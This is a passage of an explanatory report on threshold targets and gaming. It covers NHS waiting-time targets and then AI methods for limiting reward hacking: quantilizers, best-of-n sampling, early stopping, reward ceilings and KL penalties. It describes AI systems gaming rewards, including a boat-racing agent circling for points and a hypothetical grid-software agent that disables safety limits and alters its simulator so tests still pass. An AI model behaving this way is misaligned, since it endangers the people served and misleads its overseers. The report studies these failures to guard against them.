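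Bevan and Hood calculate that between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets across the studies they cite. These figures are unreliable as estimates of how common gaming was, because no one systematically audited the data and much of the evidence came to light by chance. They still show that gaming went well beyond a few rogue managers, but not whether patients would have been better off without the targets.

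### What the four-hour target did to waits, costs and deaths

The overall effect is hard to measure because England applied the four-hour target everywhere, leaving no comparison group. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the bunching to estimate what would have happened without the target. Their earlier working paper (2019) describes the method in detail and covers 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, when the target required hospitals to deal with 95% of patients within four hours.

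The researchers first counted how many patients left in each ten-minute period after arrival. The counts had a large spike just before four hours. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts below three hours and above 400 minutes, where they assumed the target had no effect, and used it to estimate how many patients would have left in each period in between without the target. They chose 400 minutes as the upper limit because it makes the surplus of patients just inside four hours equal to the shortfall beyond it.

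By this estimate, the target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes, or 8%, for patients within the affected range. Patients whose waits it cut from over four hours to under four left 59 minutes sooner on average. Across all patients, the average wait fell by seven minutes.

Deaths are harder to compare. Patients who wait longer tend to be sicker, so when a hospital moves some of them inside the limit, the death rate among people leaving between three and four hours will rise even if everybody's care stays the same. The researchers therefore calculated the death rate to expect from this change in the mix of patients alone:

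expected rate = (share who would have left by then anyway × their death rate) + (share moved forward × their death rate)

Both death rates on the right are estimates of what would have happened without the target. Suppose 70% of the group would have left by four hours anyway, with a death rate of 2%, and the target moved the other 30% from a later group with a death rate of 4%. The expected death rate without the target is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.6%. If 2.3% actually die, the target has lowered the death rate by 0.3 percentage points.

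The observed death rate within 30 days was about 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a fall of 14%. The effect shrank over time, to about 3% after a year.

The target also changed medical decisions. Among patients in the last hour before the cut-off, the rate of admission to a hospital ward was 4.6 percentage points above the expected rate of about 38%. Most of the extra patients would otherwise have gone home. Treatment on the wards did not rise detectably, so Gruber and colleagues conclude that many of these admissions were placeholders used to meet the target. The government still paid for them, and 30-day treatment costs rose by about 5%. If the fall in deaths lasts only a year and leads to no later costs, the policy cost about $43,000 for each extra year of life. The researchers compare this with a typical American benchmark of about $100,000 and a British one of $28,000 to $42,000.

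The target might have saved lives by speeding up care or by putting more people in hospital beds. To separate these explanations, the researchers divided patients into 36 groups by diagnosis. The target reduced waits most for the most dangerous conditions, and deaths also fell most for these conditions, but admissions rose no more than for others. When the wards were nearly full, the target led to fewer extra admissions than on quieter days, but its effect on deaths was about the same. Both comparisons suggest that faster care saved the lives and that the extra admissions contributed little.

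Pressure did rise near the cut-off, as expected from the step in the reward. When many patients were approaching four hours, new arrivals whose conditions usually take three to four hours to treat waited noticeably longer, apparently because doctors were turning to patients about to pass the limit. Patients with quicker problems were not delayed, so the displacement was mild and fell between patients with fairly similar needs.

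Falsified times are unlikely to explain much of the bunching. True times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and less than 1% of records looked wrong by this test. The test could not detect staff who stopped the clock by moving a patient to an unstaffed unit, as happened at Stafford, because the recorded time would be true. But such a transfer would not by itself reduce deaths.

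A more serious doubt concerns patients who had already missed the target. Gruber and colleagues use the outcomes of patients who stayed beyond four hours to estimate what would have happened, without the target, to those whose stays it shortened. If staff neglected patients once they had missed the target, more of them would have died than in a hospital without one. The estimated death rate without the target would then be too high, and the study would overstate how many lives the target saved. The study also assumes that the target did not affect people who waited longer than 400 minutes, so it cannot rule out harm to them.

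The researchers tested whether hospitals chose unusual patients to move forward. These patients were similar in age to those left behind and just as likely to have arrived by ambulance. They had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated fall in deaths too small. The estimates hold staffing and computer systems constant, so they omit any gains or losses from reorganising departments to meet the target.

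### Why the same kind of target helped some people and missed others

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, had already looked for harm from the four-hour target. Their working paper separates the neglect of unmeasured work from gaming, which they define more narrowly than this report does, as making measured performance look better than it is. Using data from all 155 English hospital trusts, they found that waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful effects critics had suggested.

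This finding is evidence against the view that the target did widespread damage. It is still consistent with the inspectors' reports, because national figures can miss gaming at a few hospitals and the inspectors looked for particular practices. It is also consistent with the placeholder admissions, which Gruber and colleagues found in later years by examining individual visits on either side of the cut-off.

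The four-hour target probably helped emergency patients overall, even though staff gamed it. This was partly because of where the cut-off fell. Patients with dangerous conditions were the most likely to stay beyond four hours, so the target mostly pushed staff to speed up care for people who needed it quickly. In Chicago, the proficiency standard was so far above the weakest pupils' level that it put little pressure on schools to help them. Anyone setting a threshold can check beforehand who is just outside it and how much they would gain from crossing it.

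Luck may also have played a part, since nobody chose four hours by working out where delay becomes dangerous. In a 2018 draft, Gruber and colleagues warned that their result applies only to this target and that other limits might not work as well. An eight-minute ambulance target is a plausible example, because a rural patient 20 minutes from the nearest depot may be just as ill as a patient in town but is much harder to reach within eight minutes.

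### A pass rate is a second threshold

Most waiting-time targets allow some failures. When the four-hour target came into force in December 2004, hospitals had to meet it for 98% of patients, and the government lowered this to 95% in November 2010. Some leeway makes clinical sense because a few patients need longer observation, and a rule without exceptions would encourage doctors to move them too soon. But a hospital may use that leeway on the patients who are hardest to deal with. In the records that Gruber and colleagues studied, patients admitted to a ward had spent an average of 223 minutes in the emergency department, compared with 155 for all patients, so they were closer to the limit and more likely to be among the permitted failures.

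A required pass rate also creates a new cut-off, this time for the whole organisation. Under the 18-week standard, introduced in 2012, at least 92% of the people on a hospital's list for planned treatment should have been waiting for less than 18 weeks at the end of each month. *Unintended consequences of the 18-week referral to treatment standard in NHS England* (Quinn, Bird and colleagues, 2023) examined monthly figures from between 128 and 139 hospital trusts, from January 2016 to September 2021. The number of trusts at each percentage showed a tall spike at 92%, followed by a sharp drop. It should have changed smoothly if trusts were simply treating patients as fast as they could.

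The spike appeared in every financial year up to 2019/20, and in each year a jump that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Missing the standard could originally cost a trust up to 2.5% of its healthcare income. The spike shrank only slightly after the NHS abolished the fines in 2017/18. Quinn and colleagues suspect that trusts still wanted to avoid looking worse than their neighbours.

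During the COVID-19 pandemic, the typical trust's share of patients waiting less than 18 weeks fell to 64%, and the spike at 92% vanished. The researchers suggest that a target motivates people who think they can reach it and discourages those who don't. However, so few trusts were near 92% that the test was unlikely to find a jump, and its results for the two pandemic years were borderline. Hospitals had also postponed much of their planned treatment for reasons unrelated to the target. The figures are consistent with the idea that an unreachable threshold no longer motivates hospitals, but they do not prove it.

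They also cannot show which patients hospitals chose. Quinn and colleagues infer that some trusts may have picked patients according to the target instead of clinical need, and argue that the target gives trusts no incentive to treat anyone who has already waited more than 18 weeks. The arithmetic suggests that it does give them an incentive, but a limited one. If 910 of the 1,000 people on a list have waited less than 18 weeks, the trust can raise its share from 91% to the 92% target by treating 11 of the other 90. Treating people who have waited only a short time would lower the share. Someone who has waited 19 weeks counts the same as someone who has waited 60, so the trust has a reason to treat the simplest cases among the long waiters, and treating a twelfth would not help it meet the target.

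In this respect, the 18-week standard is better designed than the four-hour one. Once an emergency patient has stayed for five hours, the hospital has missed the target for that patient and can do nothing more to improve its figures. A patient who has waited 19 weeks for an operation stays on the list and counts against the hospital every month until someone treats them. England also used to have targets for the share of treated patients who had waited less than 18 weeks, which penalised hospitals for treating anyone who had waited longer. NHS England dropped those targets in 2015.

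Nationally, hospitals last met the 95% emergency standard in 2015 and the 92% standard for planned treatment in 2016. NHS England's planning framework of October 2025 set interim targets for March 2027 of 82% of emergency patients within four hours and 70% of the waiting list within 18 weeks. It kept 92% as the aim for planned treatment by March 2029. If trusts do try less hard when a target is out of reach, these lower targets should restore some of that effort, but trusts may also bunch around the new thresholds.

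### Ways of softening the step

A principal can keep the idea of "enough" without relying on a single cut-off. Quinn and colleagues suggest several thresholds with different rewards or penalties. A hospital might earn one point for a patient who leaves within four hours and half a point for one who leaves within six. The doctor with one spare slot would then earn half a point by helping either patient. Each extra band makes the steps smaller but adds another, and cutting a wait from 8 hours to 6.5 would still earn nothing.

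Another option is to charge the hospital for every hour beyond the limit. This removes the jump at the cut-off but still gives no reward for going faster than necessary. An average counts every hour equally, including those within the limit. The table shows what one spare slot would earn under each scheme.

| Change in one patient's wait | Pass or fail at 4 hours | Half credit up to 6 hours | Hours over the limit avoided | Hours taken off the total |
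|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 to 3.9 hours | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 9 to 6 hours | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.5 to 2.5 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Penalizing hospitals for each hour over the limit seems closest to Simon's idea, because the pressure continues until the wait is acceptable and then stops. But a few patients who stay for days could dominate a hospital's score, and staff could still gain by stopping the clock early, though falsifying a few minutes would help them much less than it does near a cut-off. This kind of penalty is also harder to explain to the public than a promise that patients will wait no more than four hours.

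Bevan and Hood call for less predictable assessments, which would also make the threshold less sharp. They compare these to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which ones are working or what speed triggers them. An inspector could publish the rules for choosing dates and cases at random without revealing the choices in advance. Managers would have less reason to concentrate on a particular case or date, but they would find it harder to know when they had done enough.

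In 2017, NHS England stopped requiring ambulance services to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes and set a target for the average response time instead. Crews must now reach category 1 calls, which involve an immediate threat to life, in an average of seven minutes, and reach 90% of them within 15. For category 2, which includes many suspected heart attacks and strokes, the average should be no more than 18 minutes, with 90% of responses within 40. The two less urgent categories have no target for the average, only a requirement to reach 90% of calls within two hours and three hours respectively.

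The average and the 90th percentile each show delays that the other can miss. Suppose a crew answers nine calls in six minutes each and a tenth in 16, for an average of seven minutes. If the tenth call takes an hour instead, nine out of ten responses still take six minutes, but the average rises to 11.4. Now suppose eight calls take four minutes each and two take 19. The average is again seven minutes, but only 80% of responses are within 15 minutes, so the service fails the 90th-percentile test.

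NHS England also wanted to stop practices that the old target had encouraged. Services sent vehicles, sometimes several to the same call, before they knew what was wrong with the patient, and then stood down those that would not arrive first. A car or motorcycle could stop the clock even if the patient needed an ambulance to get to hospital. The reform gave call handlers more time to assess most calls. Outside category 1, if a patient needs to go to hospital, the clock now stops only when a vehicle arrives that can take them there.

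*Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), by Janette Turner and colleagues at the University of Sheffield, evaluated the trials that led to the reform. It found that services used their vehicles more efficiently when call handlers had more time, and it found no evidence that the change put patients at risk. These findings support the new way of sending ambulances more than they support the new measures. The evaluation finished before the standards applied nationally, and the programme changed the categories, dispatch and clock rules as well as the targets, so the evaluation cannot isolate the effect of replacing a cut-off with an average.

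Average targets have not prevented long delays either. In December 2022, the average response to a category 2 call took more than an hour and a half. An average at least keeps rising as patients who have already waited too long wait longer, whereas a call that had missed the eight-minute target counted the same after nine minutes as after ninety. But an 18-minute average is itself a threshold if managers get credit only for meeting it, and a service that averages an hour and a half has little hope of meeting it. For 2025/26, NHS England asked for a category 2 average of 30 minutes.

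## Limiting how hard a trained model searches: quantilizers, early stopping and reward ceilings

A developer can also have a trained model look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. The simplest way is to copy the threshold target from public administration and accept any option that meets it. This does not make the model safe, because extreme options also meet it. Suppose a trading program must earn at least 5% a year. It could buy ordinary bonds, or bet against a company and spread false rumours about it. The target does not favour the bonds, because both plans meet it, just as treating a patient and stopping the clock both met the four-hour limit.

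Simon's wandering animal rarely has this problem, because it searches so little that it usually finds an ordinary meal. But a program that can compare thousands of plans might choose the one most certain to pass, however strange. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, raises another objection. An agent that only has to reach a threshold might build a second agent that maximizes, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach it.

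Bounded optimization covers any method that deliberately stops short of the highest proxy score. Such a method is safer than a plain threshold only if it influences which of the options that pass the threshold the model selects.

### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the total probability, and picks from those actions at random in proportion to their original probabilities. If the distribution describes a person, q = 0.1 limits the agent to the tenth of that person's behavior that scores highest on the proxy, while q = 1 makes it imitate the person.

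This rule limits expected harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let p(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and let c(a) be its hidden harm, which is zero or more. The quantilizer takes each action in the top fraction with probability of at most p(a)/q and never takes the others. Therefore

expected harm ≤ sum over top actions of (p(a)/q) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum over all actions of p(a) × c(a)

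The last sum is the trusted distribution's expected harm, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most that amount divided by q. If people take a harmful action one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at most one time in 1,000. A maximizer would take that action every time if the action had the highest score. The same limit applies to building a second agent that maximizes, provided this is very unlikely under the trusted distribution.

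Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest average score of any agent that never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does. If such an agent sometimes takes a low-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is still below its limit, it can raise its average score by shifting probability to the higher-scoring action. Once no such shifts remain, the agent is a quantilizer. An agent that exceeds the limit for some action has a weaker guarantee, because all the hidden harm might lie in that action.

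A smaller q raises the average score but weakens the guarantee. Suppose that, under the trusted distribution, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and hidden harm averages 0.5 points.

| q | Average proxy score | Most hidden harm expected | Guaranteed score after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

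Here, choosing from the top tenth (q = 0.1) gives the best guarantee. Choosing from the top hundredth guarantees no more than imitation does, and choosing from the top thousandth could be disastrous.

Carey (2019) explains in *When to use quantilization* that quantilizing is not always the best choice. If no action could do more than three points of hidden harm, a maximizer would be sure of at least 97 in this example, which beats 90. If scores hardly differ between actions, imitation is better because there is little to gain by departing from it. Imitation is also the only safe choice if actions can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as harms. People might do great harm on some occasions and prevent as much on others, so that the two cancel out on average. A quantilizer could drop the preventive actions and keep the harmful ones.

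### Untrustworthy distributions and long plans

The guarantee's protection against gaming depends on how rare gaming is in the distribution. Suppose an automated hospital manager learns from staff who stop the clock early for 5% of patients, and these cases have the shortest recorded waits. A quantilizer that chooses from the tenth with the shortest recorded waits would stop the clock early half the time. The guarantee permits this tenfold increase in gaming, since 5% divided by 0.1 is 50%.

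Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a dangerous plan takes three steps, and a person would take each with a probability of 1 in 100, so the probability of the whole plan is 1 in a million. An agent that quantilizes each step separately at q = 0.1 can take each with a probability of up to 1 in 10, so the probability of the whole plan can reach 1 in 1,000. That is a thousand times the person's probability, whereas the limit for a single choice is ten times. Quantilizing whole plans would restore the limit of ten times, but the developer would need a trustworthy distribution over whole plans.

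MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do poorly when they face the same kind of decision repeatedly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to settings where each choice affects the next, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding a suitable policy. However, the extension assumes that the unknown costs are independent, and a plan whose steps are dangerous only in combination would seem to violate that assumption.

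The guarantee also assumes that the options do not respond to the selection. A comment on Carey's essay suggests that pass/fail bonuses would work like quantilizing for teachers. Good teachers, confident of passing, could stop teaching to the test, although weak teachers would still do it. A reply points out that quantilizing is more like hiring at random from the applicants above a certain score, which works best if the amount of inflated performance among them is fixed. Teachers who know the cut-off can inflate their scores further, and the mathematics does not limit how much.

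### Rewards that are wrong in a few places

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, applied quantilizing to agents that observe a false reward in some situations. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning. An agent that gave up that extra score could choose among many ways of winning, so it would be less likely to circle the lagoon.

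Their simplest quantilizer explores every state, meaning every situation it can be in, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least t and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose that a fraction f of states is corrupt and that, in the worst case, all of them look excellent but are worth nothing. The researchers assume that good states are common, so that at least a fraction 1 − t of all states passes the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most f/(1 − t), and

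average true reward ≥ t × (1 − f/(1 − t))

The best threshold is t = 1 − √f, which guarantees a true reward of at least (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt (f = 0.001), the threshold is about 0.97 and the agent falls short of a perfect reward by at most about 0.06. An ordinary agent can lose almost all of the true reward under the same conditions, because it seeks the state with the highest observed reward.

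This result depends on the generous assumptions that the agent can never fall into a trap, that it can stay in any state, and that good states are plentiful. Everitt and colleagues also give a version for agents that must keep moving, but its guarantee may be much weaker and they call it unsuitable for practical use. The agent has to choose among high-scoring plans that earn their rewards in different places. Choosing at random among all high-scoring plans would not be enough, since many of them may lead to the same corrupt state.

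A small simulation used a grid with one corrupt square, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four goal squares truly worth 0.9. With four goals, Q-learning, a standard method, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square and earned a true reward of about 0.01. Quantilizers earned between 0.67 and 0.77 with four goals, depending on the threshold, but only between 0.05 and 0.38 with one. Quantilizing therefore helped most when good options outnumbered corrupt ones. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent makes one random choice and keeps to it.

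### Best-of-n sampling as a dial

Language-model developers already use a close relative of the quantilizer called best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this as simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls it perhaps the most widely used way of improving a model's answers without further training.

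Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It can choose a harmful answer only if that answer is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's original probability. So best-of-16 multiplies expected harm by at most 16, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/16. The quantilizer's choice scores slightly higher on the reward model, averaging the 97th percentile compared with the 94th for best-of-16.

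Another way to measure the search is by how far the chosen answers move from the model's ordinary ones. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. Suppose no two answers have the same score, and let x be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. The best of n answers has percentile x with density n × x^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single answer. The average of log x among winning answers is −1/n, so

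divergence = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Using natural logarithms, the divergence for n = 16 is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 512 it is about 5.24 nats, so 32 times as many samples add only 3.4 nats. If answers can tie, the divergence may be lower, so the formula is an upper bound.

Both limits describe how far selection can go, but not whether the reward model is still reliable at that distance. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested this with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on questions with known answers. As the number of samples grew, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. A larger sample was more likely to include an unusual answer that the reward model overrated.

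The researchers' remedy is to sample pessimistically. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its predictions tend to be worse for unusual answers, so they treat the prediction error as a sign that the reward model may be unreliable and subtract it from the score:

cautious score = reward-model score − λ × prediction error

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512. The second network trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, so the other two benchmarks test how well it works on unfamiliar questions.

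| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from extra sampling, although accuracy on GSM8K still fell by 1.5 points between its peak and n = 512. On the other two benchmarks, choosing the most typical answer without the reward model worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. Much of the benefit there seems to have come from relying less on a poor reward model, so the experiment does not show that caution can make such a model useful.

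*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* uses a different kind of pessimism, which keeps the chosen answers as a group from drifting too far from ordinary ones. Yu and colleagues object that this treats all unusual answers alike, including unusually good ones. Their own penalty varies from answer to answer, but it still lowers the score of an excellent answer that is unfamiliar to the second network.

### How many samples to take

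A developer can also leave the scores alone and choose a smaller n. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the term "hacking threshold" for the point where overoptimization begins. They argue that as n grows, true quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

If so, finding the best n is easy, but the theorem seems to need a further condition. Suppose the true quality of an answer at percentile x is x − x¹⁰⁰ + x¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which fits the stated assumptions. Average quality is then 0.49 for one sample, 0.82 for ten, 0.18 for a thousand and 0.99 for a million, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds in the more natural case where quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and falls after it. A cautious developer should still test several widely spaced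 values of n instead of assuming that the first peak is the only one.

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the threshold. It also works for softer versions of best-of-n, such as picking among the n answers at random while favouring high scores, or drawing the number of samples at random. HedgeTune needs true quality ratings for some answers as well as proxy scores, so it can't replace a trusted measure. The best n for one set of prompts may also be too high for harder ones.

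### Stopping training early

Training is also a search, and a developer can limit it by stopping early. Karwowski and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when it is safe to continue. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the proxy and the goal each correspond to a direction in which the policy can improve. At first, training can move the policy almost straight in the proxy's direction. Later, the policy reaches the limits of the frequencies any policy can achieve, and training has to change direction, which may move the policy away from the goal.

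Suppose the developer knows that the directions of the proxy and the goal differ by at most 40 degrees. A training step that moves the policy at 30 degrees to the proxy is then at most 70 degrees from the goal, so it still makes some progress. A step at 60 degrees to the proxy could be 100 degrees from the goal and move the policy away from it. The safe rule is to stop once the angle to the proxy exceeds 90 − 40 = 50 degrees. In practice, this means stopping when small gains in proxy score require large changes to the policy.

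The rule avoids overoptimization if the 40-degree limit is correct, but it may lose a lot of useful training because it is set for the worst goal within that limit. A developer training a language model also cannot measure the angle directly. Later methods use other signs, such as a self-internalization gap that has stopped closing or a falling score on a held-out measure.

Early stopping applies to the whole reward at once. If a model learns to flatter users before it learns to check facts, stopping early could leave it flattering users without checking facts.

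### Ceilings on component rewards

A reward ceiling can stop training from pushing one quality too far while still rewarding improvement in the others. Suppose a chatbot's reward is the sum of a friendliness score and an accuracy score, each out of ten, and raters find friendliness above seven cloying. The developer can count every friendliness score above seven as seven, so that further friendliness adds nothing to the reward.

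*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) studied rewards made of several components and found that the point at which each component stops being useful depends on how the components are correlated. A developer who trains on friendliness alone might find that a score of seven is the right ceiling, but that ceiling could be wrong once accuracy is part of the reward. The paper's method sets a limit for each component and adjusts the components' weights during training to keep each component's score within its useful range.

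A ceiling on only one component of the reward shifts the search to the others. Once friendliness reaches its ceiling of seven, the model can raise its reward only through accuracy. The developer wants this if the accuracy score is reliable, but if invented references can raise that score, the ceiling on friendliness may lead the model to invent more of them. The safest course is to put a ceiling on every component with a known weakness and monitor the rest.

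Ceilings on every component remove the reward for exceeding them, but they bring back the problem of the plain satisficer. Many answers may reach all the ceilings, and some may be terrible in ways that no component measures. Doctors who have met a target may still care about unmeasured work, but once a model has reached all its ceilings, its reward gives it no reason to improve anything else. The model therefore still needs something to keep it close to familiar behaviour, such as a KL penalty.

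### When limited ability makes a crude proxy useful

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a good enough proxy for a very capable agent may be impossibly long to specify. If so, developers may not be able to replace limits on search with better proxies. The paper studies rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and a fully capable agent then finds the policy that maximizes it.

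One of their examples is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy measures the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most cuts happen because safety systems shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would probably do little harm, because getting a dangerous change into the software takes skill.

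Marklund and colleagues measure how much information about the designer's wishes a proxy must contain to keep a fully capable agent above a chosen safety level:

bits needed ≥ D / A

Here A is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If A is small, the designer needs a long list of good outcomes, not just one. D grows as outcomes chosen without regard to the designer's wishes become worse compared with the safety level. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. One comes up heads with probability equal to the safety level, and the other with probability equal to the average value of pursuing an unrelated goal plus half the standard deviation of that value.

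The answer depends heavily on these inputs. If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If A is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, about the size of a small digital photograph. The researchers expect real cases to need vastly more. They suggest describing a single outcome, such as the complete future record of how people use a piece of software, might take terabytes, and a designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. The formula is proven, but the claim that a safe proxy is impractical rests on these rough estimates.

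The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike a similar one. A second theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would remain enormous, though they leave more realistic generalization to future work.

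Their result for limited agents is more encouraging. They start with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, and penalize the agent for moving away from an even mixture of them. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some strength of penalty for which the agent does better than it would with no information. This requires only that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others. On the electricity grid, even a crude count of power cuts could help a limited agent choose between routine repairs, though it could lead an unlimited agent to disable the safety systems.

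The researchers call this Goldilocks' law, but they prove only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist. The proof does not show how to find them, or whether a limit that is safe for today's model will be safe for a more capable one. Marklund and colleagues also point out that developers usually train a model and then freeze it, so the finished model may not be maximizing the proxy at all. They see more promise in letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works. Their theorem assumes a fixed proxy, so it does not apply to such an agent.

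## Penalizing distance from a reference policy

Early stopping limits how long a model trains, but a model can move a long way in a short time. A KL penalty charges for the distance itself. The developer trains the policy to maximize

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The divergence averages the logarithm of each answer's probability ratio, which is its new probability divided by its old one. If training raises the share of answers that open with a compliment from one in a thousand to one in five, the ratio is 200 and its natural logarithm is about 5.3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty for a compliment is about half a point of reward. Training will make compliments more common only if a compliment adds more than that to the proxy score.

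A value of β means little on its own, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

### Rare hacks and rare good answers

The best policy under this objective has a simple formula. Call an answer's reward minus β times the logarithm of its probability ratio its penalized reward. At the optimum, every answer must have the same penalized reward, because otherwise moving a little probability from a lower one to a higher one would improve the total. Writing c for the shared value,

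reward − β × log(new probability / reference probability) = c

and therefore

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model can give an honest answer, with a reference probability of 0.98 and a reward of 1, or a hack, with a reference probability of 0.02 and a reward of 5. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the hack. With the penalty, the hack's share is about 53% at β = 1, 13% at β = 2 and 5% at β = 4. The penalty never removes the hack, and it sets no fixed limit on how much more likely the hack can become, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise the hack's share to 20% at most.

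The right β depends on the highest reward a hack can get. If the hack's reward were 9 instead of 5, its share at β = 2 would again be 53%. A developer who does not know that maximum cannot tell in advance whether β is large enough.

Suppose instead that the second answer is a correct diagnosis that the reference policy usually misses, and that it deserves its reward of 5. The arithmetic is the same, so at β = 4 the model gives the better answer only 5% of the time. The penalty depends on how unusual an answer is, not on how good it is. A developer who wants to suppress the hack but keep the diagnosis needs other information to distinguish them.

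### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Measuring how quality changes as a policy moves away from its reference requires many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against them, and tracked the scores given by both the smaller models and the original one.

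The proxy score kept rising, while the "gold" score from the large model rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence,

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes the early gains and b the strength of overoptimization. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples, and has lost all its gains by d = 4, twice the peak distance. Reinforcement learning loses all its gains at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

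Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimization. More training data also helped, although reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work found no explicit law for the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model, though a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

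Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, penalized and unpenalized runs had the same gold score once the policy had moved the same distance. The penalty raised the proxy score at any given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and goal. They concluded that the penalty worked like early stopping, but warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings. Their training method also limited how much the policy could change in each update, which may have already had some of the penalty's effect.

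Later evidence is more favourable to the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 language model to follow instructions and stopped every run early, when its win rate on the training prompts was best. Adding the penalty still raised the share of answers that a judging model preferred to a standard reference answer, from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the middle one and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest. This suggests that the penalty is more than another way to stop early. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the penalty, since the researchers tried several values of β and reported the best. The penalty is also not reliable. In one other test, a stronger penalty helped only once learning had stopped.

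Distance is also a poor way to compare optimization methods. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a developer cannot take a KL limit that is safe for one method and apply it to the other.

### When a rare answer earns an enormous reward

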